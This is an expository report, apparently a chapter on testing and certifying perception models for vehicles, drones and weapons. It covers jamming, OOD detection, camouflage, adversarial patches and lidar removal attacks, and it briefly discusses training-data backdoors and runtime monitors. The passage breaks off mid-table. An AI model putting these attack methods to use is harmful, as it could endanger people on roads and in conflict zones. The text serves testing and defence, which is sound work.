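Jamming can also harm a perception model whose own sensors are working perfectly. Satellite navigation signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a small transmitter can drown them out. The vehicle then has to estimate its position from wheel speeds and motion sensors, and the estimate drifts. Dong and colleagues note that the software that corrects a lidar scan for the car's movement relies on localisation data, and errors in that correction were among the most damaging to detection in their benchmark. An aircraft making synthetic aperture radar images has a similar problem, since a sharp image depends on knowing the flight path precisely. Many vehicles also take their common clock from satellite signals, and losing it can put camera and lidar out of sync.

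A test of jammed navigation should therefore run long enough for drift to build up, and should measure misses and false alarms as well as position error. A detector may pass after ten seconds without satellite signals and fail after ten minutes. Transmitting interference in the open is generally illegal without permission because it disrupts other users nearby, so testers usually feed it into the receiver by cable or work in a shielded room. These methods have the same advantages as the fog chamber and the same drawback, since the vehicle isn't driving through a real street while its position drifts.

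Another reason to test the data link to a remote operator is that many drones and some driverless vehicles depend on that person to check what the model reports. Jamming can cut the link while the same transmitter, or the same opponent, is degrading the radar and navigation. A system could pass separate tests of the radar, the navigation receiver and the link without ever being tested under this combination.

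Approval for an advisory role also doesn't cover acting alone when the operator is lost, as with Collins's altitude network. Even if the model's misses and false alarms stay the same, nobody is left to catch them. The test conditions should include a link that fails completely, one that fails while the machine is waiting for an answer, and one that still works but delivers the video late or in coarse blocks. The last may be the most dangerous, because the operator may believe they are supervising while seeing the street as it was several seconds ago.

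For each case, the tester records what the machine does and how far it travels before doing it. A drone flying at 15 metres per second that waits three seconds before declaring the link lost travels 45 metres with no one in control. What a machine should do next depends on its use. A delivery vehicle can usually pull over, and a drone can hold its position or return if it can still determine where it is. A weapon that needs a person's consent to fire must not fire if it receives no reply, and the test should confirm that it holds fire when its radar and satellite navigation are also jammed.

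## Testing with objects and scenes unlike the training data

A perception model can fail even when no fog, dirt or jamming has removed information from its input, because the object or scene is unlike anything in its training set. Before testing for this, the tester has to decide what the model should do, which depends on what differs from the training data.

### Changed appearance and new classes

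An overturned lorry and a horse may both be missing from a model's training images. The lorry still belongs to a class the model has learned, so the correct output is "lorry". Researchers call this a covariate shift, meaning that the inputs look different but their correct labels stay the same. If the model has not learned the class "horse", the horse is a semantic shift, meaning an object from a new class. Every label the model could give would be wrong, so it should report something like "unknown object" instead. When it does, a car must still brake for the object, and a weapon must not fire at it.

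Evaluators need one test that counts correct answers on images of overturned lorries and another that counts refusals on images of horses, because a model that refused every unusual image would score perfectly on the horses and fail on every lorry.

The model's list of labels determines whether an unfamiliar object is a new class or a known class with a changed appearance, and therefore which test applies. A new type of tank is a known class with a changed appearance for a radar model that only separates vehicles from background, but a new class for a model that names each type of vehicle. A truck in unusual paint is still a truck, even if someone chose the paint to cause an error.

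Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, note that researchers are still working on classifiers that cope with changed appearance, which suggests that such classifiers don't yet exist. They are replying to the argument that only new classes matter in practice, because a good classifier should cope with changed appearance anyway. The term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) also varies in meaning. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, reserve it for new classes and count a blurry image of a dog as in-distribution, so a certifier should check what the term covers in each test report.

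### How an OOD detector scores an input

An OOD detector is software that scores how familiar an input is and rejects the input if the score falls below a threshold. Most OOD detectors reuse numbers the classifier has already calculated. The classifier's second-to-last layer produces a list of features, z. The last layer turns z into one number for each of the K classes. These numbers are called logits, f₁ to f_K. The softmax formula then converts the logits into scores that add up to 1.

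The simplest familiarity score is the largest of these, the maximum softmax probability:

MSP(x) = max over k of exp(f_k) / [exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)].

The energy score uses the same logits but keeps their overall size:

E(x) = T · log[exp(f₁/T) + … + exp(f_K/T)],

where T is a setting that is often 1. In this form, a higher value means a more familiar input.

Suppose a model has three classes (car, lorry and person) and gives one image the logits 8, 2 and 1. Its MSP is 0.997 and its energy score is 8.0. A second image has the logits 3, −3 and −4. The gaps between the logits are the same as in the first image, so the MSP is also 0.997, but the energy score is 3.0. An energy threshold of 5 would accept the first image and reject the second, while no MSP threshold could separate them.

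The Mahalanobis distance uses the features instead. Developers calculate the average feature list μ_c for each class c in the training data, and a matrix Σ that describes how the features vary together. The distance from a new input to the nearest class is then

D²(x) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

and a larger distance means a less familiar input. The matrix adjusts for how much each feature normally varies. If one feature has a standard deviation of 2 among cars and another has 0.5, an input that is 4 units off on the first is two standard deviations from the average car. An input only 2 units off on the second is four standard deviations away, so it counts as stranger.

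In an object detector, these formulas score only the boxes, so a horse that gets no box gets no score either.

### What the error rates mean on the road

Researchers usually summarise an OOD detector's performance with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs correctly flagged against the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged at every threshold. The area under it is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

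The other common figure, the false positive rate at 95% (FPR@95), has two meanings. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold so that the OOD detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, and reports the share of strange inputs that it also accepts. Zhang and colleagues treat strange inputs as the positives, so their threshold is set to catch 95% of strange inputs, and FPR@95 is the share of familiar inputs that the detector wrongly rejects.

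The same OOD detector can have two very different FPR@95 figures, depending on whether familiar or strange images count as positives. Suppose the strangeness scores of familiar images follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of strange images follow one with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. The AUROC is 0.91. If familiar images are the positives, the FPR@95 is 25%, because a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images also accepts 25% of strange ones. If strange images are the positives, it is 61%, because a threshold that catches 95% of strange images also rejects 61% of familiar ones.

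Even a 95% acceptance rate for familiar frames is low for a vehicle. At ten frames a second, the OOD detector would reject one familiar frame every two seconds on average, or about 1,800 an hour. If an unfamiliar object is in view for three seconds of that hour, it appears in 30 frames. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers with scores such as MSP and energy, and on average more than 60% of the unfamiliar images were accepted. At 60%, the detector would flag 12 of the 30 frames, so only about one in 150 rejections would be related to the unfamiliar object.

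A stricter limit on false rejections makes the OOD detector miss more strange images. At 10 frames a second, allowing one false rejection an hour means accepting all but one of 36,000 ordinary frames. In the bell-curve example, the threshold that does this accepts about 70% of strange images instead of 25%. A monitor in service could wait for several rejections in a row before stopping, but false rejections also tend to come in runs because neighbouring frames are so alike. A certifier should therefore ask for the number of separate false stops per hour on ordinary drives, as well as the false rejection rate per frame.

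### What the public benchmarks measure

OpenOOD v1.5 is a common test for classifiers that give a whole photograph one label. Its largest version takes a model trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet and tests it on 45,000 images from those categories and five sets of images from other categories. Two of the five sets are "near", meaning hard to tell from the familiar images, and three are "far", meaning easier to tell from them. Zhang and colleagues compared nearly 40 methods and found that none was best on every dataset.

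The ImageNet test sets for out-of-distribution detection were sorted into "near" and "far" by how well existing detectors did on them, so the large reported gap between the two groups is partly a result of the sorting. The labels don't measure how much an object resembles a known class. A tester who wants to know whether a shuttle's model will mistake a mobility scooter for a bicycle has to test it with mobility scooters.

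The benchmark also has a "full-spectrum" version that adds images of known classes with a changed appearance. The OOD detector should accept these and still reject the new classes. Zhang and colleagues report that this is a significant challenge for all current approaches. This matters for vehicles because they can also encounter new classes in rain or low light.

Much of the work behind OpenOOD went into keeping the test data separate. Earlier researchers often tuned their methods on the same unfamiliar images they used for the final test. In the first version of OpenOOD, the unfamiliar images for training and testing shared some categories, which turned part of the test into ordinary classification. Version 1.5 uses different categories for training, tuning and testing. Images also have to be checked one by one, because a photograph from an "unknown" dataset may contain a known object.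 For this reason, the OpenOOD tests built on CIFAR, a set of small photographs, leave out 1,203 images from one outside dataset and 1,305 from another.

Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan test models on street scenes with objects outside the usual training classes. The model must score how unusual each pixel is. Fishyscapes includes both small real obstacles on the road and objects pasted in by software. SegmentMeIfYouCan has separate tests for unusual objects anywhere in the image and for obstacles on the road ahead, and it grades the model on whole objects as well as pixels.

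Object-level scores matter because a small share of an image's pixels can form a large false obstacle. In a two-megapixel image, a pixel false alarm rate of 1% amounts to 20,000 pixels. A pedestrian 190 pixels tall and 70 wide covers about 13,000. If the false pixels lie together, a 1% rate could put a phantom obstacle larger than that pedestrian in every frame.

Good results on any of these benchmarks do not show that a detector will work against an opponent. Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024) report in *RODEO* that out-of-distribution detectors do far worse, sometimes worse than chance, when someone deliberately alters the images.

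### A radar test of whether strange inputs cause errors

If a model made most of its errors on unfamiliar inputs, a tester could estimate its accuracy at a new site without labeled data by counting how many inputs the out-of-distribution detector flags. Rainey and colleagues, who work at US Navy and Air Force laboratories and the company Dynetics, tested this idea on synthetic aperture radar images of military vehicles.

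In one study, researchers trained a small neural network, ResNet-20, on simulated radar images and tested whether it could recognise ten types of vehicle in measured ones, which are expensive to collect. The measured images came from MSTAR, a standard dataset, and the simulated ones from SAMPLE, a dataset made to match it. The researchers used 806 simulated images and added strong random noise to them during training. On a group of measured images used for tuning, networks trained with the best noise level were right 73 to 92% of the time, compared with 11 to 26% for networks trained without noise. The researchers trained 50 copies with different random starting weights and studied four in detail.

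The OOD detector used a nearest-neighbour method. For each image, it took the 256 features from the network's second-to-last layer, scaled this vector to length 1, and measured the distance to the closest training example. It flagged the image as an outlier if that distance exceeded 99% of the distances among the training examples. Using the tenth or hundredth closest example instead gave similar results.

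| Test images | Flagged as outliers | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with added noise | 1.3–1.6% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Measured, similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Measured, from about 30° elevation | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of small objects | 100% | no correct class |
| Pure noise | 100% | no correct class |

The ranges cover the four networks. The networks did better on the clean simulated images than on the measured ones, but a tester who relied on the outlier counts would conclude the opposite. The counts are just as misleading for the images from about 30°, where one network had 88% outliers and got 26% of the images right, while another had 96% outliers and got 81% right.

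Across all 50 networks, the share of images accepted as familiar was only weakly related to accuracy. The correlation was 0.36 for measured images at similar angles, which accounts for about 13% of the variation in accuracy, and 0.02 for the images from 30°. Rainey and colleagues conclude that out-of-distribution (OOD) detection cannot substitute for measuring performance.

The flags still give some information about single images. On the measured images at similar angles, all four networks were more accurate on accepted images than on flagged ones. The most accurate network was right on 92% of accepted images and 78% of flagged ones. If it had refused every flagged image, it would have avoided 96 of its 172 errors but discarded 336 correct answers. This might be a reasonable trade for a weapon, where a false target is a very serious error, but hardly for a car that has to stop each time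 it refuses an image.

The exact figures warrant caution for several reasons. The clean simulated images look unusual partly because every training image had noise added, so a developer could reduce those flags by including clean images among the reference examples. Some of the measured test images were also used to choose the noise level, which probably slightly inflates the accuracy on that set. The set from 30° has only 114 images of two vehicle types. The table reports one OOD method, though the team says a second gave similar results.

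The study also does not test the case that matters most in target recognition, an unfamiliar vehicle that resembles a target, such as a civilian lorry with roughly the same radar outline as a missile launcher. All its radar images of vehicles showed types that the networks had learned, and the only new classes were photographs of small objects and pure noise, which are easy to reject.

### Why the usual scores fail

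Li and colleagues argue that the common scores don't measure what the tester wants to know, which is whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) and similar scores measure how unsure the model is about which known class to choose, and the Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual the features are.

One experiment illustrates the problem with features. A network trained on small photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks classified about 95% of new ones correctly. When it was given photographs of dogs, the Mahalanobis score distinguished them from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. To separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks, the network had learned features that dogs share, and its training had not required any that separate cats from dogs.

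A model can be uncertain about familiar images and confident about unfamiliar ones. For example, it may be unsure whether to label a photograph of a familiar desk scene "keyboard" or "mouse" when both are present. When Li and colleagues tested using uncertainty to distinguish familiar images of this kind from images of new classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. ImageNet models were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong to no class they had learned, as about familiar images.

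The obvious remedies are of limited help. One is to train the model to give low confidence on a collection of strange images. In the team's test, this improved the detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy on known classes with a changed appearance by more than 10%. A car using this model would detect more unfamiliar objects, such as horses, but recognise fewer overturned lorries.

Another remedy is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a model on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups. Developers can also train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning. But the networks agree more as the training data grows, even on strange inputs, so this warning can get weaker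 as the model improves.

The criticism is persuasive about what the scores measure, but it doesn't prove that the scores are useless. Li and colleagues estimate the lowest possible error by training a linear classifier on both familiar and strange features, and they call the remaining error irreducible. A more complex classifier might separate some features that the linear one can't, so the true limit could be lower. Li and colleagues also say that training on many more classes generally helps, although the largest model they tested still had more than 5% irreducible error on a hard dataset.

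Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more favourable. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, they write that OOD detection works reasonably well in practice, and suggest that real data and the benchmarks may have properties that make it easier. Both views could be right, because a score that measures the wrong thing can still detect new classes if they happen to cause uncertainty or unusual features. A certifier has to find out whether new classes do this on the roads where the vehicle will drive.

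### What mathematics rules out

More data and better networks cannot remove every limit. In 2022, Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved that no method can detect all kinds of strange input. They call OOD detection learnable for a set of situations if one training method, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as desired to the lowest possible risk in every situation in the set. If α is the share of strange inputs in use, the risk of a rule h is

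R(h) = (1 − α) · R_in(h) + α · R_out(h),

where R_in is the error on familiar inputs and R_out is the error on strange ones.

The first difficulty is that familiar and strange inputs can overlap. Suppose a fraction α of all frames are strange, 10% of familiar frames and 10% of strange frames look exactly alike, and a rule can separate the rest perfectly. Accepting the lookalikes gives a risk of 0.1α, and refusing them gives 0.1(1 − α). If 1% of frames are strange, accepting is better (0.1% against 9.9%). If 90% are strange, refusing is better (1% against 9%). The training data contains only familiar frames, so α can't be estimated from it, and no training method can produce a rule that makes the better choice in both cases.

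Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can be impossible even when familiar and strange inputs don't overlap. A finite training set always has gaps, and an input that falls in one could be either strange or a familiar kind that nobody recorded. The training data is consistent with both. For standard neural networks, they found that detection is learnable in this setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet that condition, but a grey image of only 64 by 64 pixels has about 10 to the power of 9,864 possible versions, so nobody could collect more than a tiny fraction of them.

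Fang and colleagues also found that detection can be learnable when strange inputs are always at least some fixed distance from familiar ones, as when both the objects and the style of the images are clearly different. This agrees with the radar study, where the OOD detector rejected every photograph and every noise image. They conclude that developers need different methods for different settings. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024), a later version by three of the researchers, adapts the theory to the usual test metrics and keeps the impossibility results.

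Garov and Chaudhuri replied with a weaker definition. Fang and colleagues require a limit on the number of examples that holds for every situation in the set, while Garov and Chaudhuri also allow training methods that take as many examples as the situation demands. Under this definition, several negative results become positive, including some where strange and familiar inputs are separate but have no minimum distance between them, provided that the data is smoothly distributed. Garov and Chaudhuri also proved that separation alone is still not enough, which disproved one of Fang and colleagues' conjectures.

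The weaker definition makes the theory less pessimistic but gives a certifier little to use. A developer still can't work out in advance how many hours of driving to record. The guarantees also depend on how far strange objects are from familiar ones, or on how smoothly the data is spread, and nobody can check that distance for an object that has not appeared yet. The theory therefore gives no basis for claiming that an OOD detector catches "anything unfamiliar", although a claim about named kinds of object can be tested.

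### Holding out classes, sites, seasons and sensors

Testers usually set aside a random part of a model's data for testing. Rainey and colleagues point out that this part is statistically identical to the training data, so it cannot show what happens when conditions change. Testers need to set aside whole groups of data instead, before development begins. Zhou and colleagues say that a radar recogniser should cope with new types of target, unseen imaging conditions and other sensors, including ones with different frequency bands or resolutions. The equivalent for a road vehicle is to hold out some object classes, some sites, one season and one camera model.

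A held-out class must be absent from every training image, including the background. If unlabelled horses appear in the background of traffic images used for training, the object detector learns to ignore horses. Models built on large general-purpose networks are harder to test, because those networks may have been trained on millions of pictures of the "new" class. The tester should ask what that training data contained and prefer classes unlikely to be in it.

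The result depends largely on which unfamiliar classes are tested. Aeroplanes and random noise are very easy for an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector to reject, so the test should include objects that resemble known ones and could plausibly turn up. For a shuttle that recognises bicycles, these might be mobility scooters and cargo tricycles. For a radar model, they should include civilian vehicles about the size of its targets.

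Testing at new sites and in new seasons shows whether the model still gives correct answers, and a new site also shows whether it has been relying on familiar backgrounds. With recordings from five sites, developers can train five times, leaving out a different site each time to test on, and report the worst result as well as the average. They will probably train the final model on all five sites, so the tester should withhold a sixth site to test that model at the end. The same applies to seasons and cameras. After testing each change separately to find its effect, the tester should try some together, such as a new class at a new site in winter.

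Developers must set the thresholds using groups of recordings other than those held out for testing. If a developer adjusts the refusal threshold on the held-out winter recordings, those recordings are no longer a test of an unseen winter.

The results should keep correct answers and refusals apart, as in this table of invented counts for one test.

| | Correct label | Refused | Wrong label | Nothing reported |
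|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pedestrians at a new site | 900 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| 200 cattle, a class left out of training | not possible | 120 | 50 | 30 |

If the developer counted every correct label and every cow the model refused to label as a success, the combined score would be 1,020 out of 1,200, or 85%. That score would not show that the model failed on 40% of the cattle. With only 20 cattle in the test and the same failure rates, the score would rise to 89%, though the model would be no better.

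The outcomes in the columns also differ in how much harm they can cause. If the car treats every refused object as an obstacle, it will still brake for the 60 refused pedestrians, and the greatest danger comes from the 30 people and 30 cattle for which it reported nothing. For a weapon, wrong labels are the worst, particularly if any of the 60 mislabelled pedestrians and cattle were labelled as targets. The approval should set a separate limit for each column, and another for refusals per hour on ordinary drives, since a model can always refuse more cattle by refusing more of everything.

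## Testing with decoys, camouflage and false signals

In mid-2026, photographs appeared of Russian military trucks painted with zebra stripes. The trucks carry supplies through Russian-held Ukraine, where Ukrainian drones had been attacking vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Experts told RFE/RL that the stripes are meant to confuse the AI systems that help the drones find targets. A model trained on plain green trucks may not recognise a striped one, even though a person can easily see it. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin said that any one pattern would work only briefly, because the drones' developers can retrain the model on thousands of images of striped trucks. The Russians can then change the paint, and recent photographs already show a truck with swirls.

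According to UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories*, a November 2026 article based on a report in The Moscow Times, Russian troops have put mannequins in uniforms and helmets next to mock machine guns in pickup trucks to imitate the mobile teams that shoot at drones. Other mannequins stand in small dugouts along the highways.

Neither report gives figures on whether these measures work. UNN says there is no reliable data on the mannequins, and the experts who discussed the paint gave opinions but no measurements. In an older case, Russia laid tyres on the wings of parked aircraft in 2023. A year later, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models had trouble recognising such aircraft, but she gave no error rate.

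To tell whether the stripes fool the model, an analyst would need to know how many striped and plain trucks passed under the same drones, and how many of each the model reported. A count of destroyed trucks wouldn't be enough, partly because an operator who picks the target may hit a striped truck that the model missed. Brave1, a Ukrainian defence innovation body, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike, while Russian military bloggers cited by UNN claim that the drones can identify targets independently.

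A developer who retrains a model to catch repainted military trucks has to make it less strict about what a military truck looks like, and it may then mistake more of the civilian trucks on the same roads for military ones. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy gave the example that nobody would want a model trained on military buses to start detecting school buses as well.

### Four kinds of deception

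The stripes hide a real target and the mannequins present a false one, so they need different tests. The table adds two kinds of deception that depend more closely on the model or the sensor.

| | What the opponent does | Error to measure | What the tester varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy | Sets out an object that looks like something else | False alarms | Type of object, realism, surroundings |
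| Camouflage | Changes the appearance of a real object | Misses and wrong labels | Pattern, area covered, background |
| Adversarial object | Displays a pattern or shape designed to make a particular kind of model err | Either | The model it was designed against, knowledge of the defence, distance and angle |
| Spoofed signal | Sends a false signal into the sensor | Either | Make of sensor, aim, distance, vehicle speed |

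Camouflage and adversarial objects can look alike, since both may be a printed pattern on a vehicle. A tester needs to compare the pattern with a random one of the same size to find out whether its design matters. If the random pattern causes as many misses, the model performs poorly on unusual surfaces in general, and an opponent could cause those misses without knowing anything about the model.

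### What the opponent knows, can touch and can afford

A threat model is a written statement of the opponent's knowledge, access and budget. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model and can design a pattern against it directly. A black-box attacker can't see the model's inner workings, so they usually design the pattern against a similar public model and hope it also works on the target.

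Attacks also differ in how hard they are to carry out. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), a study of lidar security, notes that jamming is straightforward but usually easy to notice. Spoofing needs precise aim, exact timing and continuous contact with the sensor, which is hard to maintain against a moving vehicle. An adversarial object only has to be in place, but it affects a small area and its effect may depend on the type of model.

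The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) describes backdoor attacks, in which an opponent with access to the training data tampers with it so that the finished model fails only when a chosen trigger appears. Because nobody can test every possible trigger, the committee recommends making such tampering difficult and using a simulated backdoor to check that the system's runtime monitor detects the failure.

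A test result holds only for the threat model behind it. Let A be the set of attacks that a threat model allows, and m(a) the miss rate under attack a. The certifier wants to know the worst case,

M(A) = max over a in A of m(a).

A red team, meaning a group authorised to act as the opponent, can try only some of the attacks in A. The worst miss rate it finds is therefore a lower bound on M(A), apart from sampling error. If the opponent turns out to know more or have more money, A grows, and M(A) can only stay the same or rise. (Mathematical guarantees against patches work from the other side and give an upper bound, but only for the patches they cover.)

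Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) show in *ARMOR* how much the attacker's knowledge matters. ARMOR is a training method meant to protect detectors that look for cars from above. The attacker may put one printed patch on the roof of their own car but change nothing else in the scene. The team trained on 780 images from a fixed camera above a side street and tested on 63 more. The table gives the detectors' average confidence scores for the real cars. A detector normally reports a car only if the score is at least 0.50.

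| Patch on the car | Ordinary fine-tuned detector | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Designed without knowledge of the defence | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Designed with knowledge of the defence | 0.14 | 0.62 |

ARMOR did much better than the ordinary detector and the other defences tested. A random patch lowered its score by only 0.05, so most of the damage from the other patches came from their design. But ARMOR's score of 0.62 depended on the attackers' method. The team tried five changes to the knowledgeable attack, one at a time, and the scores ranged from 0.66 down to 0.48, which is below the reporting threshold. If the team had stopped after the first change, ARMOR would have looked safer than it was.

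The averages also hide misses. The scores behind the 0.62 had a standard deviation of 0.20, so if they followed a bell curve, about a quarter of the cars would score below 0.50. The tester's computing resources can limit the threat model as much as the attacker's. Designing patches to lie around a parked car with knowledge of the defence would have taken over 600 times as much computation, so the team tested only an existing set made without that knowledge. ARMOR scored 0.78 against those patches, but this is little indication of how it would perform against an opponent willing to do the extra computation.

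### Attacks that weakened on real products

Stickers and posters can make a sign-recognition model miss a traffic sign. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed consistent success against one commercial car in real driving conditions. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested how far such results extend to other cars.

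The study tested three published attacks, designed to hide stop signs or 25 mph speed limit signs, on four production cars from 2023 and 2024, all from leading brands in the United States. Each attack was designed against two public models because the cars' own software is secret. One car could read both signs and the others only one, which made 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public model, each tested three times.

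In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack never worked. In the other two, which both involved the stop sign and the same car, it worked all three times. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original researchers tried their patterns on models they were not designed for. Poor copies of the attacks probably don't explain the difference, because the reproduced versions worked about as well as the originals, or better, on the models they were designed against.

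The team found one likely reason, which is that some of the cars keep detected signs in memory. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed every time the car could detect it. If the car has ten independent chances and the attack succeeds at each with probability 0.9, the sign stays hidden throughout only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the time. Memory makes a fake sign more likely to work, because the car only has to detect it once. If the car has a 10% probability of detecting the fake at each of ten independent chances, it would accept the sign 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, of the time.

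When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results to allow for this memory, the success rates of some attacks fell to 6.6% or less, from reported rates of about 50 to 90%. But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the only car the attacks fooled had it, and the one car without it was never fooled.

The tests don't show that production cars are safe from these attacks. An attack that works half the time would still fail three times in a row in one case out of eight. For safety, the team drove at 5 mph on a rooftop car park in bright sun. At that speed, a car has about 22 seconds to detect the sign over the last 50 metres, compared with under four seconds at 30 mph, so hiding a sign may be easier at normal speeds. The attackers also knew nothing about the software in any of the four cars.

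Lidar spoofing has also proved less general than early work suggested, at least for creating false objects. Early studies had almost all used one first-generation model, the VLP-16, and many assumed that an attacker could make it register points in any chosen shape. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) worked with nine lidars of two generations. They confirmed the assumption for the VLP-16, making it register over 6,000 false points, enough to draw a recognisable car or person. In a comparison of seven of the lidars, they could control the shape only on the VLP-16.

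Most of the newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses at random, and one marks its pulses so that it can recognise their echoes. Manufacturers added these features mainly to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with each other, but the features also prevent an attacker from placing false points precisely. The newer models still accepted anywhere from 28 to more than 19,000 scattered false points, so a certifier can't transfer a spoofing result from one lidar to another, even within the same generation.

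### Attacks that persisted

Removing real objects from lidar data proved a more lasting problem. Sato and colleagues found a removal attack that doesn't depend on the lidar's timing, so random pulses don't stop it. It displaced more than 5,000 points in an area ten metres square, enough to hide five cars. Researchers sometimes class this attack as spoofing, because the lidar accepts false echoes, and sometimes as jamming, because the real scene is lost among them. A test report should state the effect, which is that an object in plain view goes undetected.

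The attack had little effect on lidars that mark their pulses until many of the same researchers adapted it. In a 2025 conference paper, *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues report that the new version removed over 96% of the points within the attacked area on three commercial lidars. The adapted attack requires partial knowledge of how the target lidar scans.

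They also tested the attack outside the laboratory, aiming from the roadside at a car travelling at 60 km/h, starting when it was 110 metres away. Earlier tests on moving vehicles had used speeds of at most 5 km/h and distances of at most 15 metres. The original removal attack succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which the team took as its braking distance. The adapted version succeeded every time until the car was 40 metres away.

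In a separate removal test by Sato and colleagues, a vehicle running Autoware, a widely used open-source driving system, failed to detect an SUV-sized object and hit a mock car. They ran the test at 5 km/h, at night, on a closed private road. They have shown the sensor failing at road speed, but have not shown a driving system crashing at that speed. They also assume a straight, flat road and a lidar at a known height in their threat model. Even so, the effect held up much better outdoors than that of the traffic-sign attacks.

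A drone that follows a person keeps its distance by holding the bounding box around the person at the same size in the image. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) gave the person an umbrella printed with an adversarial pattern. The tracking model locked onto a small part of the umbrella, the box shrank, and the drone moved closer as though the person had walked away.

Tests on recorded video measured how reliably the tracking model's box around a person shrank. A pattern designed against the model scored 53.6% on average, while an umbrella printed with a photograph of the person scored 36.0%, so an ordinary image produced much of the effect. With a new person in a new place, the scores fell to 34.0% for the pattern and 12.6% for the photograph. Patterns designed against one model scored only 4.0% on another, though a simpler version that happened to resemble a standing human scored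 13.1%.

In physical tests where the attackers had full knowledge of the model, the drone started at seven distances between 6 and 12 metres. It came within nine metres, close enough for a net gun, in every run with every model. This is weak evidence, because some runs began inside that range. The drone came within half a metre every time under the full version of the attack, which was tested on two models, but never under the simpler version, which was tested on all four. For safety, an experimenter moved the drone forward by hand until the box was back to its original size, so these runs don't include wind or flying errors.

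The team then tried the umbrellas on three commercial drones, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, DJI Neo and HoverAir X1, without access to their software. In one run, the Mini 4 Pro was flying forward at 5 metres per second and descending at 2.5. The attack affected all three drones, and the demonstrations ended in captures or crashes, so a low average score on other models did not mean real products were safe. When a drone reacts to a shrunken box, it moves closer, the pattern becomes larger in its view, and an early error can lead to more.

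Printing didn't weaken the patches in *ARMOR* either. On real car roofs, Wang and colleagues measured an average confidence of 0.01 for the unprotected detector, 0.38 for the fine-tuned one and 0.75 for ARMOR. These values are close to or lower than those from computer tests of the same patches. They printed only patches designed without knowledge of the defence, so the stronger attack, which uses that knowledge, remains untested outdoors.

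### Whether more sensors solve the problem

A common proposal is to add sensors of different kinds, so that an opponent has to fool all of them. This can help. Paint that confuses a camera doesn't change the shape of a truck that lidar detects, and an unheated mannequin may not look like a person to a thermal camera. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from an attack that used false laser signals to corrupt a vehicle's estimate of its own position. The vehicle's motion sensors, which the laser can't reach, detected the attack and reduced the resulting error.

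But motion sensors can't detect whether a pedestrian is standing in the road. The vehicle needs another sensor for that, and every such sensor has its own weaknesses. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) describes an early experiment in which an object on a vehicle's roof hid the whole vehicle from lidar 80% of the time. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) lists overlapping sensors among the proposed defences against lidar spoofing, but reports that the researchers who proposed them did not think they met every requirement. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (April 2026) cites evidence that existing countermeasures to the removal attack could not prevent missed pedestrians.

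The benefit also depends on how the system combines its sensors. Suppose an attack hides a person from the camera 50% of the time and from the lidar 80% of the time, independently. If the system reports a person when either sensor finds one, the attack succeeds in 40% of cases (0.5 × 0.8). If both must agree, it succeeds in 90%, because fooling one is enough. A decoy with the same success rates passes 90% of the time if either sensor is enough and 40% if both must agree. With simple rules like these, adding a sensor reduces either missed detections or false detections and increases the other.

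More elaborate fusion can do better, but it can also learn to rely mainly on one sensor, as the tests with lost sensors showed. Real attacks on the two sensors aren't independent either, since an opponent who knows about both will look for an object that fools both. A tester should show the same object to all the sensors at once, record each sensor's output and the system's, and then have the red team attack the combination. A certifier can then credit the second sensor with the improvement measured under that attack.

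### Testing against an opponent who adapts

Defences often appear most effective when tested against attackers who don't take them into account. Xie and colleagues tested two published systems that monitor a tracker's output and raise an alarm when it looks inconsistent. The table shows how often each system raised an alarm, averaged over four tracking models.

| | PercepGuard | VOGUES |
|---|---|---|
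| Ordinary tracking | 0.7% | 3.7% |
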